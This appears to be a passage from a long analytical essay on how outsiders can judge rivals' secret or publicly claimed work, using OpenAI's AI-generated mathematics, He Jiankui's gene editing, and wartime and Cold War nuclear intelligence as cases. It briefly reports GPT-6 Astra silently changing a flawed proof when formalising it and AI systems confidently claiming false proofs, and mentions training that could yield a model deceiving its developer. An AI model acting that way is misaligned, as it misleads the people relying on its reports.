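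The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under an agreement announced in March 2025, members can share information directly with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing is voluntary, and competition law makes companies wary of discussing their commercial plans.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. The pledge gives the evaluators no legal right of access, so what they can read and disclose depends on the terms each company sets.

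| Channel | Who reads the information | What could reach a rival |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 reports | The Office of Emergency Services, which may inform other parts of government | An anonymous yearly summary of incidents, from 2027 |
| EU reports and documentation | The AI Office and, for some incidents, national authorities | Usually nothing beyond what the provider publishes |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Whatever another member decides to share, if the rival is a member |
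| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators | Whatever their terms let them publish |

A rival can learn more from California's anonymous summary than the public can, because it knows what it reported. If the summary lists three incidents of one type and the rival reported one of them, it can infer that other companies reported the other two, but not which companies.

Evaluators could be more useful. Redwood Research, for example, read OpenAI's unpublished analysis of how it had accidentally graded chains of thought, then published a judgement of that analysis. Suppose an evaluator has a 0.9 chance of noticing a particular attempt and is free to say what it found. If it says it found no such attempt, the outsider's estimate falls from 0.17 to 0.02. If the evaluator needs the company's permission to speak, its silence might leave the estimate almost unchanged.

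All these channels can miss a failed experiment. The incident reports depend on harm or the threat of it, and the European documentation covers only models on the market. A company that tests a technique on a small model, finds that it doesn't work and drops it may have nothing to report to anyone. An embedded evaluator might notice, but only if the company's terms cover abandoned research.

### How much is a claim worth?

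A public claim poses the reverse problem, because the outsider knows what the group says but not whether to believe it. Write p for the prior probability that the result is real, a for the chance that the group would claim a real result, and b for the chance that it would claim a false one. Then:

P(real | claimed) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

First Proof found that AI systems available at the time produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review. So p was 0.2, and a and b were both 1. The formula gives a probability of 0.2 that a claimed proof is right, the same as p, because a claim of success carries no information when the source always makes one. If the systems had admitted failure on six of the eight problems they got wrong, b would have been 0.25 and the probability would have been 0.5, without any improvement in their mathematics.

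OpenAI was more selective about its own entry. It attempted all ten problems with an internal model, consulted experts and then said that at least six of the solutions were probably correct. Mathematicians soon found possible flaws in at least one of the six. If that one was wrong and the other five were correct, 83% of its selected claims were right. Those models are now out of date, so these results don't show how well current ones perform, but an outsider should still ask how a group decides which successes to announce.

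False claims can be honest mistakes. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found solutions already in the literature. The website listing the problems called them "open", which meant only that its owner, Thomas Bloom, didn't know of a solution. Someone estimating b should therefore include misunderstandings, which are probably much more common than fraud.

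### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had made the first gene-edited babies, twin girls he called Lulu and Nana. He said he had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable the CCR5 gene when they were embryos. Most strains of HIV use the protein this gene makes to enter cells.

Several scientists knew part of this beforehand. He Jiankui told Matthew Porteus at Stanford in February 2018 that he intended to go ahead, and Porteus tried to talk him out of it. In April, He emailed Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate, about the pregnancy. Mello replied that he disapproved and would rather not be kept informed, according to emails obtained by the Associated Press. Neither Porteus nor Mello told the public, so an outsider who followed the field closely and reasoned that she "would have heard" about such an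 experiment would have been wrong for months.

He Jiankui added the trial to a Chinese clinical trials registry on 8 November, long after it had begun. *MIT Technology Review* found the documents and published a story on 25 November. The Associated Press, which had interviewed He in advance, then reported the births, and He released videos announcing them.

How much someone should have believed He Jiankui's claim that day depended on how likely he was to announce it falsely. Scientists had been publishing experiments on edited human embryos since 2015, so many laboratories had the idea and the ability, but very few would have been willing to start a pregnancy. Suppose the prior probability that he had done it was 0.02, and that he would have announced it with probability 0.5 if he had. If the probability that he would have announced it without having done it was 0.005, the claim was true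 with probability 0.67. If that probability was 0.02, the figure falls to 0.34.

The choice between those figures depends on which earlier claims seem comparable. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement, announced a cloned baby in 2002 and never produced proof. But He Jiankui worked at a university, had registered a trial and was about to face specialists at a conference in Hong Kong, where a hoax would have been hard to sustain. He presented data there on 28 November and revealed a second pregnancy.

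He never published the full study in a scientific journal. *MIT Technology Review* printed excerpts from his unpublished manuscript a year later. The best confirmation came from investigators in Guangdong province. In January 2019, the state news agency Xinhua reported their preliminary findings, which confirmed the twins and the second pregnancy. In December, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison, and Xinhua then reported that three edited children had been born. The court held the trial in private to protect the people involved, so this verification rests partly on a sealed record.

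| What He claimed | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|
| Twins were born from embryos he had edited | Investigators confirmed it |
| Another woman was pregnant with an edited embryo | Investigators confirmed it, and a third child was born |
| An ethics committee had approved the work | Investigators found that he had forged the approval |
| The edits could protect the children from HIV | Nobody has shown this, and the edits didn't match the natural mutation known to give resistance |
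| The editing had not harmed other genes | No independent laboratory appears to have published tests of the children's DNA |

A single probability for "He's claim" would have hidden the fact that the most astonishing claim was true while a routine one about paperwork was false. The top row answered the question for a laboratory wondering whether a rival had already made edited babies. A laboratory hoping to cite the experiment as evidence of safety would have needed the bottom row, which remains open.

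### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

In September 2026, OpenAI said that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing mathematical problems but didn't say which ones, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Nobody could therefore check the claim. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts from the model, grouped into 372 families of related results, which gave mathematicians hundreds of separate claims to read.

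OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company revised fourteen more. Accounts differ on who found the problem, which matters for judging how reliable OpenAI's own checks are. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

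Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts is 0.4%, but that figure doesn't measure the error rate, because some manuscripts run to 170 pages or more and few people can have read many of them closely. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his field and thought seven were relevant. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

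A closer check of a smaller sample found more mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI tool for refereeing proofs, found a significant mistake in all eleven OpenAI preprints it examined. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision. A manuscript can therefore be wrong as written even though its theorem is true.

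The same notes show why several favourable reviews may provide little more evidence than one. GPT-6 Pro repaired a flawed proof in another AI-assisted paper, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding assistant Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found an error that broke the proof. Reviewers built on similar models may miss the same errors as the author.

### With and without a machine-checked proof

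Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Translating an ordinary proof into such a language is called formalisation. Roughly 42% of the main results in the release have a formalisation, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) surveyed 38 of the families, selected for their famous problems, and labelled the headline result as formalised in 19. These include the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find approximate answers to certain problems. A claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of geometric objects had no formalisation. Xie didn't run the Lean code, so the labels record what OpenAI supplied, not what anyone has independently checked.

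A missing formalisation is only mild evidence of error, because formalising a proof can take an enormous amount of work. Epoch AI gives the example of an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had formalised yet.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 main results are false and that formalisation would have exposed all of them. The 42 formalised results are then all true, and the 10 false ones are among the other 58. An unformalised result would have an 83% chance of being true, compared with 90% for the whole release. The chance is lower for a result that relies on others. If a manuscript's own argument has an 80% chance of being right and it relies on two other manuscripts with the same chance, there is a 51% chance that all three are right, assuming their errors are independent. The three withdrawals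 show how one mistake can spread to manuscripts that rely on it.

Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement entered into it, which may differ from the theorem in the manuscript. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a manuscript in OpenAI's collection whose theorem requires a two-dimensional object. The formal version omits that requirement, and OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its documentation.

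Such mismatches are common even in careful work. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people formalised by hand and reviewed. Later audits by AI models found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In 7 other cases, the audits found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which its theorem was false. FormalConjectures, a larger collection with 3,604 formal statements, has needed 511 fixes. These projects aren't OpenAI's, and all the known mistakes in the 50 have been corrected, so the rates are only a reason for caution about formal statements that nobody else has reviewed.

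Checking the match is still much easier than checking a whole proof. In one large project that Qiu and colleagues describe, a reviewer had to examine 14 of 227 linked items to confirm that the main theorem meant what it should. AI can't yet check the match reliably. The best of the six models they tested judged 82.7% of their examples correctly, while always answering "doesn't match" would have scored 56%.

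Even when the Lean statement matches the written one, the Lean proof may differ from the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. Astra used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

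Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At one point, the paper states a bound that needs information about four extra derivatives, but the Lean code proves a weaker bound that needs five. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen believes the code does prove the theorem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

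| What an outsider wants to know | Result with a Lean proof | Result without one |
|---|---|---|
| Is the theorem true? | Almost certainly, if the code runs and the formal statement matches | Depends on expert reading |
| Is the written argument correct? | Still needs expert reading | Needs expert reading |
| Is the result new? | Needs a search of the literature | Needs a search of the literature |
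| Did the model produce it in the way OpenAI describes? | Can't tell | Can't tell |

After an earlier batch of results from Astra, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. A rival could easily mistake such a result for evidence that OpenAI's model had invented a method.

The last row matters most to someone trying to learn what OpenAI has done internally. OpenAI says that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating this as unverified until other people can run the model. A correct theorem doesn't confirm the claim, because it would be just as correct if a hundred agents and a team of mathematicians had worked on it for a month. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published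 the results it considered significant. Sutherland wants it to publish the failures too, and without them an outsider can't calculate how often the model succeeds.

### A public claim with a sealed proof

On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. It gave the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it. Anyone else had to rely on OpenAI's description of the sealed proof.

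The committee released the Lean code first. The critic Peter Woit then argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the result was much weaker than the announcement implied. OpenAI had presented it as part of one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Woit pointed out that the official problem description rules out this weak kind of existence proof unless its author also establishes further properties of the theory. He was objecting to what the theorem meant, which Lean can't check.

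After about a month and much criticism, the committee released the manuscript as well. It maintained that it had a responsibility to check an important claim before distributing it. Woit replied in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so withholding the proof only prevented others from challenging it. His argument is stronger, because a delay can't protect the public from a claim it has already heard. Publication had also narrowed OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. An outsider who hears a claim without its evidence should therefore consider a modest version of it more likely than the headline.

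Sealing the manuscript also protected less than it seemed to. Woit notes that within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to reconstruct explanations of the proof from it. A developer that publishes machine-checkable evidence may also give competitors much of the argument.

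## How accurate have past judgments about secret rival programmes been?

Enough government files from the Second World War, the early Cold War and the run-up to the 2003 Iraq war are now public to compare what outsiders believed about some secret programmes with what those programmes were actually doing.

### The German bomb that the Allies feared

Many physicists on the American atomic bomb project thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. They had some evidence, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and Germany had started uranium research early. Germany also quickly rebuilt a Norwegian heavy water plant after Allied commandos and bombers damaged it, according to HistoryNet. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and The New York Review of Books reports that the only use anyone could think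 of for a stockpile was a uranium chain reaction.

On 22 June 1942 Arthur Compton, head of the American project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had no access to intelligence about the German work. He assumed that German physicists knew what the Americans knew and had acted on it.

The Germans knew roughly the same physics but reached a different decision. In February 1942 the German army concluded that uranium research would not affect the war soon and passed it to a civilian ministry. In June, the month of Compton's warning, the physicists told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that with their resources a bomb would take at least three to five years, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm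 Hall*. After that they worked mainly on a reactor. Compton was right that Germany had the idea, but he assumed that Germany reasoned as he did about whether to pursue it. People who took the heavy water as a sign of a bomb project made a different mistake. They assumed that because Germany had the capacity to work on a bomb, it was doing so. Germany was trying to start a chain reaction, but it had no project to turn one into a weapon.

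By the end of 1943, the British had correctly concluded that a German atomic weapon was unlikely. They had a spy at a German scientific publisher, they could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, and they saw no factories on the scale a bomb would need. Their argument from silence was fairly good because so large an industrial effort would have been hard to hide. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, agreed in January 1944, but he would not consider the question settled until someone had explained away the reports that Germany had raw materials and had taken an early interest.

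Groves had already set up the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the advancing armies. In November 1944 they reached Strasbourg, where several German nuclear physicists worked. The captured scientists wouldn't talk, but the mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers that convinced him Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one soon. Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the following spring, when the Allies seized the remaining scientists and materials. He may have been right to prepare for an unlikely danger, but the evidence that worried him was weak, since a country building only a reactor would also have had uranium and an early interest in fission.

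### What the Germans believed about the Americans

From July 1945 the British held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. The prisoners believed they were far ahead of the Allies, according to Physics Today's *Bomb Apologetics*.

On 6 August 1945 a British officer told the captured German scientists about Hiroshima. Otto Hahn, who had helped discover fission, said he hadn't thought a bomb would be possible for another twenty years. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker doubted that the weapon had anything to do with uranium. According to *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), Heisenberg suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the government into believing in it. They accepted the news only after hearing the official announcement at nine o'clock. Heisenberg then recalled that the German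 Foreign Office had asked him about a year earlier whether an American threat to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden was credible, and that he had said no "with complete conviction".

The Germans had had a few clues. American colleagues had sent Hahn material until 1940, and he could tell from it that the Americans were interested in fission. An acquaintance of Weizsäcker's had written that year that he was separating isotopes with General Electric. But the group seems to have judged what the Americans would do by what Germany could do. Paul Harteck, a chemist, said Germany could never have put 56,000 workers on the job. Heisenberg said the physicists wouldn't have dared to ask the government for 120,000.

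Compton, like the Germans, assumed that the other side would make the same choices as his own. He overestimated the Germans as a result, and they underestimated the Americans. Because the error can go in either direction, an outsider needs to know more than that people tend to project their own reasoning onto a rival.

Historians distrust much of what the prisoners said later, especially their claim that they had never wanted to give Hitler a bomb. Their first reactions are more credible because they were embarrassing. According to the transcript in German History in Documents and Images, Walther Gerlach, who had directed the research at the end of the war, also warned the others about what they said in front of two Englishmen. That suggests he didn't suspect the microphones.

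### The graphite result that the Americans withheld

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were heavy water and graphite, a form of carbon. In spring 1940 Herbert Anderson and Enrico Fermi at Columbia University found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Their colleague Leo Szilard asked them not to publish their measurement. Fermi thought the request was absurd, but the senior physicist George Pegram eventually asked him to keep the result secret.

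In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured a much higher neutron absorption in graphite than the Americans had. Germany abandoned graphite and relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of. The historian Weart wrote in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that publishing the American number might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Heisenberg also blamed Bothe, saying in 1967 that air between the graphite blocks had spoiled the measurement.

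Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this story in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime results using modern data because both sides had relied on the same wrong figure for how often carbon scatters neutrons. Absorption here is in millibarns, which measure the effective target area each nucleus presents to a neutron.

| Material | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
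|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite that Bothe tested | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Graphite made for the first American reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon, Bothe's estimate | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Pure carbon, American estimate of 1942 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

German scientists had calculated that a graphite reactor could tolerate an absorption of at most 7.8. Even the corrected figure leaves almost no margin, so Bothe was right that the best German graphite was impractical, though he was badly wrong about pure carbon. The cause was boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons very strongly. Air gaps can't have been the problem, because Park and colleagues calculate that just 1% of air would have raised the absorption to 17.7.

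The Americans were no better than the Germans at measuring how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Fermi's 1940 figure of 3.0 millibarns was close to the modern value, but Park and colleagues think errors in his experiment produced it. In January 1941, within two weeks of each other, he and Bothe each burned graphite to test the ash for impurities. Both missed most of the boron because it had escaped during burning. The American programme moved ahead once it found a Pennsylvania supplier of unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for its graphite.

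Reed (2020), in *Walther Bothe's Graphite*, still calls the German measurement mistaken, and the figure for carbon was wrong. But the Germans did not give up graphite because of that figure alone. Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen reported the boron impurity in April 1941. In its February 1942 review, the army mentioned the boron and judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Germany was also desperately short of coke for its steelworks. Publishing Fermi's number in a journal would have shown the Germans that purer graphite could work, but they would still have needed a way to obtain it. Weart's suggestion therefore looks much weaker than it did in 1976.

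This case also shows that an approach that failed for one group may still work for another. In February 1941 even Szilard thought other moderators looked more promising than graphite. If he had learned then that a physicist of Bothe's standing had rejected it, the Americans might have dropped it too because of an impurity in the German graphite.

### When would the Soviet Union have a bomb?

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecasts that the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates made about the first Soviet bomb.

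| Date of the estimate | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| December 1947 | Probably not before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The earliest date in the first estimate was only four months too late. After nearly three more years of analysis, the date judged most probable was almost four years too late.

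Other forecasters did worse. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that Groves predicted a Soviet bomb would take twenty years, because he doubted that Soviet industry could support the work, and that President Truman thought the Soviets would never build one. British intelligence did better, predicting January 1951.

The analysts again assumed that the Soviet Union would proceed as the United States had. They believed that in June 1947 the Soviets had, at best, a small reactor like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Americans needed 31 months to get from that reactor to their first test, and counting 31 months from June 1947 gives January 1950. But the Soviets knew a bomb would work, and they had spies in the American project. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the Soviet test, says espionage saved them a year or two. That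 would account for at most about half of the error in the mid-1953 date.

The analysts were confident mostly because prewar surveys showed little good uranium ore in the Soviet Union. But by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence didn't know about.

The CIA did have a clue that the surveys were wrong. In December 1946 an engineer reported that a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was making very pure calcium. The plant soon turned out to be shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole of the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Producers could use calcium this pure to extract uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons a month could have yielded 60 tons of the metal a month. So much calcium had no other plausible use. In mid-1947 a source obtained shipping papers for three rail cars of the calcium bound for a Soviet uranium plant.

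The analysts noticed the conflict. They wrote that known Soviet ore reserves couldn't support a project of that size and inferred that it was going badly. They could instead have concluded that the reserves were larger than the old surveys indicated. The shipments were recent and well documented, and aerial photographs supported the source's account, whereas the surveys covered only deposits found before the war.

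The CIA then kept its estimate even when the evidence behind it changed. In July 1948 it told Truman that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than it had thought. The text, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The analysts had based that date largely on a shortage of ore, so once they believed there was more, they should have brought the date forward or explained why not. They had heard that Soviet leaders were worried about slow progress in 1947, which gave them some reason to expect a delay, but not to keep the same date.

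Knowing what a rival can produce also doesn't reveal which method it is using. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the CIA knew in 1951 that the Soviet Union could make heavy water on a large scale, but not that the Soviets had chosen graphite for the reactor that produced their plutonium.

### How air filters caught the Soviet test

The US Air Force had meanwhile built a system that didn't depend on guesses about Soviet industry. Its aircraft carried filters to catch radioactive dust from a bomb test. On 3 September 1949, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked some up. This was the system's 112th alert, and natural causes explained all of the previous 111. The chance that the next alert was a bomb was 1/113, or less than 1%, by the rule of thumb for small samples used earlier.

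More flights and rainwater that the US Navy had collected then supplied better samples. A private laboratory and Los Alamos separately identified the products of recent fission, and the Air Force dated the explosion to the last days of August. Truman announced the discovery on 23 September. Burr thinks Stalin was probably stunned, because he hadn't known that the Americans could detect a test. Soviet officials didn't admit to the August explosion and tried to suggest that they had had the bomb since 1947.

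Three days before Truman announced the Soviet atomic test, the CIA repeated in a paper that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953. Steury says the forecast last appeared on 24 August, but Burr cites this later paper by number and date. Parts of the American government already had strong evidence of the test, but the paper's writers evidently did not.

The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress in October that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, which his agency had called the earliest remotely possible date. An estimate that gives both an earliest and a most probable date should be judged mainly on the second, because otherwise its author can pick whichever is closer.

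### Iraq, where missing evidence counted as concealment

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies jointly estimated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They put the chemical stockpile at probably between 100 and 500 tons. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country. It reported in autumn 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The group found only a small number of old chemical munitions.

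The agencies had based their estimate on aluminium tubes that could have been parts for enriching uranium, on satellite pictures of tanker trucks at suspected chemical sites, and on a defector, code-named Curveball, who described mobile biological laboratories. The tubes were for conventional rockets, the trucks had ordinary uses, and Curveball had made up his story. The US Senate's intelligence committee concluded in July 2004 that most of the main judgments either overstated the evidence or were not supported by it. The committee blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had active programmes.

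A presidential commission reported in March 2005 that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof, requiring proof that Iraq had no weapons and attributing the lack of evidence for weapons to Iraqi deception. Suppose an analyst starts with a 0.9 probability that Iraq has a stockpile. If a search would miss a real stockpile 30% of the time, an empty search lowers her estimate to 0.73, a second to 0.45 and a third to 0.20, provided the searches are independent. If she assumes that Iraq can hide a stockpile from any search, her estimate is still 0.9 after a thousand empty searches. Iraq might have been that good at hiding weapons, but she would have needed evidence of this other than the empty searches.

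Inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 war found a nuclear programme well ahead of what American agencies had expected, and Iraq denied having an offensive biological programme until 1995. Lord Butler's British inquiry of July 2004 found signs that analysts had overreacted to earlier mistakes of this kind because they were determined not to underestimate Iraq again.

Analysts also misjudged how Saddam Hussein saw his own position. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons, whereas analysts had assumed that a ruler with nothing to hide would prove it to get the sanctions lifted. The commission also found that analysts had reported growing activity at suspected chemical sites while satellites were photographing those sites more often, which may explain the whole increase. Anyone counting traces of a rival's work should therefore check whether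 the monitoring has increased.

The Iraq estimate and the attacks of September 2001 led to formal standards for American intelligence reports. *Better Together* describes a test in which fifteen people used these standards to rate the reasoning in 64 reports on invented problems. Individual ratings were unreliable, and the study recommends at least three raters. One reviewer with a checklist may therefore miss an error like the one about Iraq.

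### How well do intelligence forecasts do overall?

The best-known systematic study, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), is much more encouraging. Mandel and Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what later happened, and rated both their calibration and discrimination as very good. Calibration is perfect if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

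Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, warn against reading too much into the Canadian results. Almost all the forecasts (96%) covered less than a year, and 59% covered less than six months. Tetlock's earlier research, in which political experts predicted poorly, often used periods of five years or more. The Canadian questions also seem to have been fairly easy. Analysts answered more than half of them almost perfectly, and raters judged the questions' difficulty afterwards, when an outcome can seem more obvious than it was.

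An average score can also hide a disastrous mistake. These studies use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over the forecasts. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Suppose that at the start of every month from January 1946, an analyst had put the chance of a Soviet nuclear test that month at 1%. By the end of August 1949 she would have been nearly right 43 times and very wrong once. Her Brier score would be 0.022, which is excellent, though she would have missed the only event that mattered. Tetlock and Mellers point out that underpredicting a big event is usually worse than overpredicting it, but the score penalises both errors equally.

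*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) compared American intelligence reports with a prediction market run for intelligence staff. The reports often used vague words instead of numbers, so readers converted the wording into probabilities. The market was more accurate, but its participants could give exact numbers and were under less pressure to justify them, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the analysts' judgment.

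A more basic limitation of all these results is that they measure how well analysts predict visible events, and we have hardly any measurements of how well analysts detect hidden ones. In Policy Options, Mandel gives a typical Canadian forecast, that two countries were very unlikely to launch an offensive war within six months. After six months, everybody knows whether that happened. But if the question is whether a competitor ran a secret experiment last year, the answer may never come out, and then researchers can't score the forecast.

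### Why the famous cases can't give an error rate

Counting the cases in this section would overstate how often outsiders get secret programmes wrong, because historians and official inquiries write about spectacular mistakes far more often than about correct judgments. Suppose an agency makes 100 judgments about secret programmes and gets 90 right. If half of the 10 errors become famous, but only one in thirty of the correct judgments does, people will later know of five errors and three correct judgments. Anyone who counts only those eight will put the agency's error rate at 63%, when it was 10%.

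It's also unclear what to count. Compton was wrong about Germany in 1942, and the British were right about it by the end of 1943. The CIA correctly believed that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb, but its forecasts of the date were wrong and too similar to count as separate errors. The Senate committee, the presidential commission and the Butler inquiry all examined the same failure.

Finally, outsiders could learn the truth in these cases because the Allies occupied Germany, an American-led team searched Iraq, and a nuclear explosion scattered debris across the Pacific. A small experiment that a company ran and abandoned leaves no comparable evidence. To measure how often outsiders misjudge such experiments, researchers would need a list of judgments written down in advance, including the unremarkable ones, and access to the companies' records of what they had tried.

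## What should a group do while it does not know?

A laboratory considering a risky experiment has to decide long before it could see a rival's files. Somebody there will often argue that the rival has probably done the experiment already, so going ahead adds little risk. The strength of this argument depends on how the technique could do harm.

### "They have probably done it already"

The argument is strongest when the harm can happen only once. For example, once a method for making a dangerous pathogen is public, publishing it again does little further damage. If making the method public has an expected harm of H, and the chance that this has already happened or will happen anyway is a, then a group that publishes it adds an expected harm of H(1 − a). If H is 100 and a is 0.8, the group adds 20.

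People can easily overestimate a by counting discoveries instead of releases. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) says that until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all of them kept it secret. Then staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced together the mechanism and published it. They could truthfully have said that others had already discovered it, but nobody had released it. A rival's secret discovery should raise a only insofar as the rival might leak it.

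A release is also much easier to detect than a secret experiment. If a careful search finds nothing, the method probably isn't public yet, so most of a must come from a guess that somebody will publish it later. That guess can be circular. If five groups each expect the other four to publish, each may conclude that its own publication hardly matters, and then all five publish. The guess also leaves out timing. If a vaccine will be ready in three years, releasing the method today is far worse than releasing it in four years.

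The argument fails when every trial carries its own risk of an accident. Suppose each run of an experiment has a 2% chance of letting a pathogen escape. The next run still has a 2% chance, whether a rival has run the experiment fifty times or never. The same is true of a training method that sometimes produces a model that deceives its developer, because each new model can go wrong separately.

Some dangers lie between these two cases. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose research could cause a disaster that permanently ends both their profits. Disaster strikes as if the technology had crossed an unknown threshold, and only the leading firm can cross it. A firm that repeats what the leader has done adds no risk, so "they have already done it" is a sound argument if it is true. If there is only a 17% chance that the rival has gone as far, the firm should expect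 to add 83% of the risk of going first. The firm also has to know how far the rival went. If Pachocki's statement about Astra's depth is accurate, a developer that wants to loop its model a hundred times can't take reassurance from Astra's record.

### What a lack of disasters shows

A rival's attempt can still be evidence about how dangerous a technique is. Suppose a group thinks a technique is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 20% chance of visible harm per trial, or fairly safe, with a 1% chance. It then learns of one trial that did no visible harm. The probability that the technique is dangerous falls only from 0.50 to 0.45, because even a dangerous technique would do no visible harm in 80% of trials.

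Usually the group doesn't know whether anyone has run a trial. If there is a 0.3 chance that somebody has, the chance of seeing no harm is 0.94 for a dangerous technique and 0.997 for a fairly safe one. These chances are so close that seeing no harm is almost no evidence that the technique is safe.

| What the group knows | Probability that the technique is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 |
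| One trial took place and did no harm | 0.45 |
| There was a 0.3 chance of a trial, and nobody has seen any harm | 0.49 |
| The same, but outsiders would notice only 30% of harmful trials | Just under 0.50 |
| Fourteen trials took place and did no harm | 0.05 |

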